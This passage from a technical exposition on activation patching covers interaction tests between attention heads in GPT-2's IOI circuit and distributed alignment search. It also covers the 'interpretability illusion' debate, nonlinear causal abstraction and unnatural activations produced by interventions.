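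Kadu and colleagues prove these results for idealised connections, with one number per component and infinitely many patches. With finitely many patches, some polynomial of high degree always fits, whatever the connection.

### How visible the hidden term is in trained models

In a trained model, B's recomputed values scatter around the fitted line, so the hidden term is small but not exactly zero on single patches. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 experiments in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on five tasks, including IOI and naming capitals. Each experiment used one prompt and the outputs of two attention layers, with 448 single patches and 256 joint ones. They summarised each layer's output by its component along the direction that separates the logits of the two candidate answers.

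Single patches were at least slightly sensitive to all ten dimensions in every experiment. To see how well single patches could detect the hidden term, the researchers estimated the term from the activations, without using the model's answers, and compared its mean square on joint and single patches that they had not used for the estimate. The mean square was more than ten times as large on joint patches in 171 of the 185 experiments.

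Randomly chosen terms sometimes reach a ratio of ten too, but the predicted term had a higher ratio than 95% of random terms in 180 experiments. The simpler term (a − a₀)(b − b₀), which ignores the connection between the layers, had a ratio above ten in 144 experiments. It did fairly well because, for many of the connections, patching the first layer hardly moved the second along the measured direction.

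These ratios measure how clearly an interaction would show up if the model had one, not whether it has one or how large it would be in logits. The researchers also chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and many of the experiments share prompts.

One of their preregistered predictions failed. They expected a circuit found with one kind of patching to lose faithfulness when tested with another kind, but the result did not meet their criterion for such a loss, and the two kinds found largely the same components. They point out that a circuit is only a set of components, so it can't represent different hypotheses about how the components' outputs combine.

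### The four-point contrast

Kadu and colleagues' test measures B's effect twice, before and after changing A. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A's output is u and B's output is v, and let u₀ and v₀ be the clean outputs. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the clean prompt to get Y(u₀, v₀).
2. Patch B alone to get Y(u₀, v).
3. Patch A and hold B at its clean output to get Y(u, v₀).
4. Patch both to get Y(u, v).
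5. Subtract B's effect in the first two runs from its effect in the last two:

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, v₀)] − [Y(u₀, v) − Y(u₀, v₀)]

If T is zero, changing A's output to u does not change B's effect. In the example, T is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 under mechanism 1 and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 under mechanism 2. The calculation uses the heads' full outputs, without summarising them as single numbers or assuming a polynomial.

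T resembles the interaction between two noised components. But that interaction lets B recompute when only A changes, so it also includes the effect of signals that A sends through B. Holding B clean in step 3 blocks those signals, so a nonzero T means that the rest of the model combines the outputs of A and B non-additively.

The test requires two runs beyond those used in single patching. This takes little compute for one connection, but testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small with just one choice of u and v would take about 20,600 extra runs per prompt.

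### From S-Inhibition heads to Name Movers

Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. A was one of the four S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, and B was one of the three Name Movers. They tried all 12 pairs on three prompts, and 31 of the 36 cases gave usable results. Each case covered 256 combinations of u and v.

In the median case, the root mean square of T (an average that gives large values more weight) was 0.007 logits. The median share of the Name Mover's typical effect was 2.62%, so reusing an effect of 0.5 logits after an S-Inhibition head changes would give an error of about 0.013. The error could be much larger for individual combinations, since the largest T in a case was typically 17.4% of the Name Mover's effect, or 0.087 for an effect of 0.5.

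The researchers also fitted a cubic model to single patches to predict T. Its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always guessing zero.

They then registered two criteria and repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts, three from each of eight sentence templates. Under these criteria, the median size of T for a template had to be below 0.10 logits, and below 1% of the Name Mover's swing, in at least seven templates. The swing is the full range of the logit difference across patches of the Name Mover alone, some of which push its output beyond its value on either prompt. All eight templates met both criteria.

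The first criterion was easy to meet because 0.10 logits is more than ten times the original result. The second is more informative, but the swing had typically been about 6.5 times the Name Mover's typical effect, so 1% of the swing is roughly 6.5% of that effect. The template medians ranged from 0.52% to 0.88% of the swing, and the worst single case reached 6.86%.

The researchers compared the circuit's heads with four control heads that have no known role in the task, but the comparison gave no clear answer. Their plan required T to be more than ten times the numerical noise in at least 90% of cases in both groups. T met that threshold in all 281 usable cases from the circuit but in only 111 of 268 control cases. The control heads are also all in the first four layers, so even a clear difference might have come from depth instead of function.

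Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory because their plan required every criterion to pass. The missing comparison does not undermine the finding that T is small for these heads, but it leaves open whether the connection between S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers is unusual in this respect.

### Why larger interactions are still possible

Name Mover 9.9's interaction of −2.281 with the rest of the model is compatible with a T of 0.007. The interaction comes from changing everything outside the head, while the four-point contrast changes only one S-Inhibition head.

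Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that an interaction is at most proportional to the size of both changes, and one head's output usually changes much less than everything else combined. Many small interactions between pairs can also add up.

S-Inhibition heads act mainly by changing the Name Movers' queries, and so what the Name Movers copy. The contrast also leaves out this effect, because it fixes the Name Mover's output in every run. Much of the S-Inhibition heads' large interaction with the rest of the model may arise inside the Name Movers.

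Measured effects do change a lot in tests that let later heads recompute. Noising S-Inhibition head 8.6 reduces the harm that Negative Name Mover 10.7 does from 1.25 to 0.62 logits, probably because 10.7 then writes something different. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, ablated ten heads of the circuit in all 1,024 combinations. The effect of head 9.9 varied by about 0.8 logits depending on which of the other nine were ablated.

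Backup heads are another case where a measurement in the intact model may not hold when another component changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measuring heads only one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

The near-additivity that Kadu and colleagues found therefore applies to how the later layers combine what an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover write. The effects of two ordinary patches on these heads need not add, because patching the S-Inhibition head alone also changes what the Name Mover writes.

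### A checklist for patching studies

Kadu and colleagues turn their results into six recommendations:

1. Decide which kinds of mechanism to consider, and how to summarise each component's output, before using the model's answers to adjust either choice.
2. Save the activations that the patches produce as well as the model's answers, because the activations determine which mechanisms the experiment can tell apart.
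3. Use the same range of patch strengths when comparing two kinds of patching, and don't choose the summary from the data used for the comparison.
4. Check a fitted model against joint patches that played no part in the fit before trusting its error bars.
5. Run the four-point contrast before claiming that an effect carries over. State which outputs the test covers and how small T must be, and measure numerical noise by repeating the runs with a different batch size.
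6. Allow for results that are not independent because they share heads or prompts, and for differences in how much the measurements vary.

The third recommendation comes from the easy mistake of comparing joint and single patching over unequal ranges. In that comparison, joint patching appeared to constrain at least one hypothesis less well than single patching in 105 of the 185 experiments. After the researchers matched the ranges, this happened in only nine.

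## Patching directions and subspaces instead of whole components

One activation can hold several pieces of information. For example, the S-Inhibition heads in the IOI circuit write both the repeated name and its position. Researchers can separate such signals by patching only the part of the activation that holds one of them.

That part need not be a set of neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the example of two neurons that store two values, x₁ and x₂ (each 0 or 1), in a coordinate system tilted by 20°:

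neuron 1 = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

neuron 2 = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Patching either neuron changes a mixture of both values. But 0.94 times neuron 1 minus 0.34 times neuron 2 gives x₁, so patching along the direction (0.94, −0.34) changes x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged.

Let h be the activation in the current run, h* the activation saved from the other run, and v a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The patch is

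new activation = h + (v · h* − v · h) v

The dot product v · h measures how far h extends along v. The patch replaces that number and leaves the part of h at right angles to v unchanged. For a subspace with several dimensions, the formula becomes h + P(h* − h), where P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace. If the subspace is the whole space, the result is h*, as in ordinary patching.

As in ordinary patching, the measured effect is exact. The interpretation relies on linearity because it assumes that a concept occupies a linear subspace and that one can change it there while the rest of the activation stays fixed. Suppose two neurons hold a and b, each 1 or −1, and the concept is whether they have the same sign. No single direction holds this concept. Patching both neurons can change it, but this also overwrites whatever else a and b represent.

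### Learning the subspace from an algorithm

Researchers rarely know in advance which direction to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others developed, learns the direction by comparing the network with a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For AA and AB, it finds a match and a mismatch, so it returns "false". For BA and AA, the first check gives a mismatch. If we copy that mismatch into the run on AA and AB, the algorithm has two mismatches and returns "true".

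If a subspace of the network holds the result of the first check, patching that subspace between the same two inputs should also turn "false" into "true". DAS trains on many such cases. It keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust a rotation of the activation space until the patched network gives the same answers as the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new cases in which the patched network and the algorithm agree. In a small network trained on the pairs task, DAS found a rotation under which the network matched the algorithm, although this was not apparent from the weights.

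Causal abstraction is the theory behind this comparison. Roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if each intervention on the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network with the same result. Geiger and colleagues treat causal mediation analysis as the special case in which the algorithm is a three-variable chain from input to mediator to output. Their theory does not require the subspaces to be linear, because they worry that this would be too restrictive and prefer to treat linearity as a hypothesis to test.

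### How a patch can create a pathway

DAS chooses a direction by whether patching it changes the model's answer in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can have this effect even if it doesn't represent the concept when the model runs without patching.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The output ignores h₁. It depends on h₂, but h₂ is dormant, meaning that it has the same value for every input. Only h₃ passes x on. Here are the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

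| Direction patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (h₁ − h₂)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching along h₁ + h₂ works as well as patching h₃. The two runs differ in h₁, so they also differ along the combined direction. The patch splits that difference between h₁ and h₂, and the change in h₂ affects the output. Patching either direction alone would not work, because h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ never varies.

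This network is linear, so the effects of orthogonal directions add exactly. Patching h₁ + h₂ adds 4, patching h₁ − h₂ subtracts 4, and patching h₃ adds 4, for a total effect of 4. Patching h₁, h₂ and h₃ separately instead gives effects of 0, 0 and 4. Both lists are correct, so we can't use additivity to tell which set of directions describes the mechanism.

Makelov and colleagues argue that MLPs in transformers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Suppose an attention head passes a concept to a later head through the stream, and an MLP lies between them. The MLP reads from the stream, so its activations will usually differ with the concept even in directions that don't affect its output. Other directions in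 its activation space can write the concept's direction back into the stream. Patching along the sum of one direction of each kind can work even if the MLP normally has no part in the task.

### Name positions and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a trained model using pairs of IOI prompts such as "Mary and John … John gave a book to" and "John and Mary … John gave a book to". The answer is "Mary" in both, but the S-Inhibition heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to the second name in one prompt and the first in the other. Copying only this signal from one prompt to the other should therefore make the model answer "John".

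They trained DAS to find a single direction for the signal at the last token, once in the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after layer 8. The original circuit study had found no significant role for the layer 8 MLP. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", as a percentage of its value without patching, and how often the model's prediction switched to "John". A fall of more than 100% means that the logit for "John" is higher than the logit for "Mary" on average.

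| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Switched to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| … without the part the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| … without the part the Name Movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect disappears when they remove a part that cannot affect the output by itself, as one would expect from the toy network. The stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect in the corresponding test, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a success for DAS. (Later components between them use every direction in the stream, so the test counts only what the three Name Movers' queries use.)

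They also checked the stream direction independently by computing the gradient of the Name Movers' attention, which gives the direction that most strongly shifts attention from one name to the other. This gradient direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the learned direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and patching along it lowered the logit difference by 111.5%. They use the gradient for large changes as well as small ones because the attention scores depend linearly on the stream, apart from the normalisation scale, which varies little between prompts.

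To study factual recall, they used GPT-2 XL and learned a separate direction for each pair of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. Patching the MLP activation along this direction often changed the answer to that of the other prompt. The effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also showed that such a patch corresponds to a ROME-style edit of the MLP's weights, which would explain why edits can succeed in layers that don't store the fact.

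### Whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these directions an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that the patches behave this way but reject the label. The earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary with the input, and these can include directions that have no effect on later layers. A good direction can therefore have a large component that has no effect on later layers.

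They illustrate this with h₃ in the toy network, which both sides regard as a sound direction. The output uses only the direction (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃ along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 with that part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ appears to fail the test. But this calculation uses the shortened vector without rescaling it. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their case, but rescaling the vector to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because this network's output uses only one direction. So the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network, whichever side is right about GPT-2.

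They also object to the evidence from trained models. They read a switching rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and point out that the logit difference can fall by a large fraction when the output barely changes. If the probability of "Mary" drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. That warning about the measure is fair, but it hardly applies here, because the ordinary logit difference is about 3.5 and a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of that size would reliably change the answer.

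The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. A direction trained on a single pair of prompts only has to reproduce one known answer, so it may not work on any others. The IOI directions don't have this problem, since Makelov and colleagues tested them on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got almost the same results, with an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Most of the position signal entered through layer 8's attention heads, but they found none in any single head using DAS. The two groups largely agree on where the position signal is but disagree about what to call the MLP direction.

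Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might really contain two subspaces whose effects normally cancel, like h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. They also concede that calling one direction illusory assumes that heads and MLPs are the right units of explanation. But they found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so an effective patch in the MLP is poor evidence that the trained one has learned anything about them. They recommend using DAS in the residual stream, which all information at a position must pass through, and confirming the result with evidence other than the model's answers.

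### Without the linear restriction

DAS with a rotation can only find linear subspaces. A researcher could look for concepts stored in other forms by replacing the rotation with a more flexible invertible map. The patch then applies this map to both activations, replaces part of one result with the matching part of the other, and applies the inverse map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps this comparison loses its meaning. Any algorithm for a task can match any network perfectly, provided that:

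1. the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
2. different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
3. every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
4. the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
5. the network solves the task.

Under the second condition, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activation, as a lookup table would. Under the third, it can turn the patched result into an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map then implements the algorithm itself, regardless of how the network computes its answers.

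The theorem proves only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. On the pairs task, nonlinear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly in every layer of the network, while rotations matched it much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. The drop with rotations might seem to show where the network does its checks, but it depends on the kind of map used. Nonlinear maps reached over 80% even on a network with random weights.

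One test used the Pythia language models and a simple IOI algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, with 100% accuracy. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a near-perfect match throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

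The linear restriction is useful because a rotation can select and recombine directions but cannot compute much by itself, so a high score has to come largely from structure already in the activations. But a rotation will miss or distort a concept with a nonlinear encoding, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that report such encodings. Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes.

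Linearity is not a complete safeguard, as the directions in the random MLP show. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves. They lean towards the linear hypothesis because linear maps follow the model's progress, but they say they have no formal justification for this preference.

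Testing on new kinds of input helps to expose a map that performs the task itself. Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear IOI maps did badly when the names used in testing differed from those used in training. The same maps had done very well on new sentences with familiar names, so generalisation is a matter of degree.

### Activations the model never produces

Patching a subspace, unlike ordinary patching, combines parts of two activations, and the result may be an activation that the component never produces on any input. In the toy network, h₂ is always 0 in ordinary runs, but the misleading patch sets it to 2.

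Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how easily patching can produce activations unlike natural ones. Suppose a class of inputs produces activations that fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that some pair of activations will cause this problem for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also tested three existing methods, including a version of DAS, and in each case the patched activations differed from natural ones more than natural activations differ from each other.

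Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the claim the experiment is meant to support. For example, later layers may use only the sign of a number that is usually 1 for some inputs and 3 for others. Patching a 1 in place of a 3 can create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. This divergence is harmless to a claim about what the output depends on, though it could matter for a claim about the layers in between, whose activations may have changed.

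A divergence is harmful if it switches on a pathway that is inactive in normal use and so misleads the researcher. Their example is a small network with three ReLU neurons, which assigns an input to class A if the neurons' sum is positive and to class B otherwise. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the average A activation and the average B activation:

| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
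|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted inputs count as A, so the experiment seems to succeed. But the first counts as A only through neuron 3, which is never active on a natural input.

The same patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. At a signal of 0.9, no natural input in the example counts as C, but the first shifted B input does, because neuron 3 also contributes to C. At a signal of 0.5, that input counts as A, so the effect is hidden. Testing every context to rule out such effects is infeasible.

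Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the concept values the patched activation should have, and penalise the patched activation for its distance from this average:

penalty = ½ (distance)² − ½ (cosine similarity)

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Another version of the penalty applies only to the learned subspaces. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this version alone, instead of on the network's answers, reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. The learned subspaces also worked better on groups of classes not used in training.

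The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling them apart. The penalty's target can also be unnatural, because it is an average. In the three-neuron network, the average of the two A activations gives a sum of 0, so the network would assign that average to class B.
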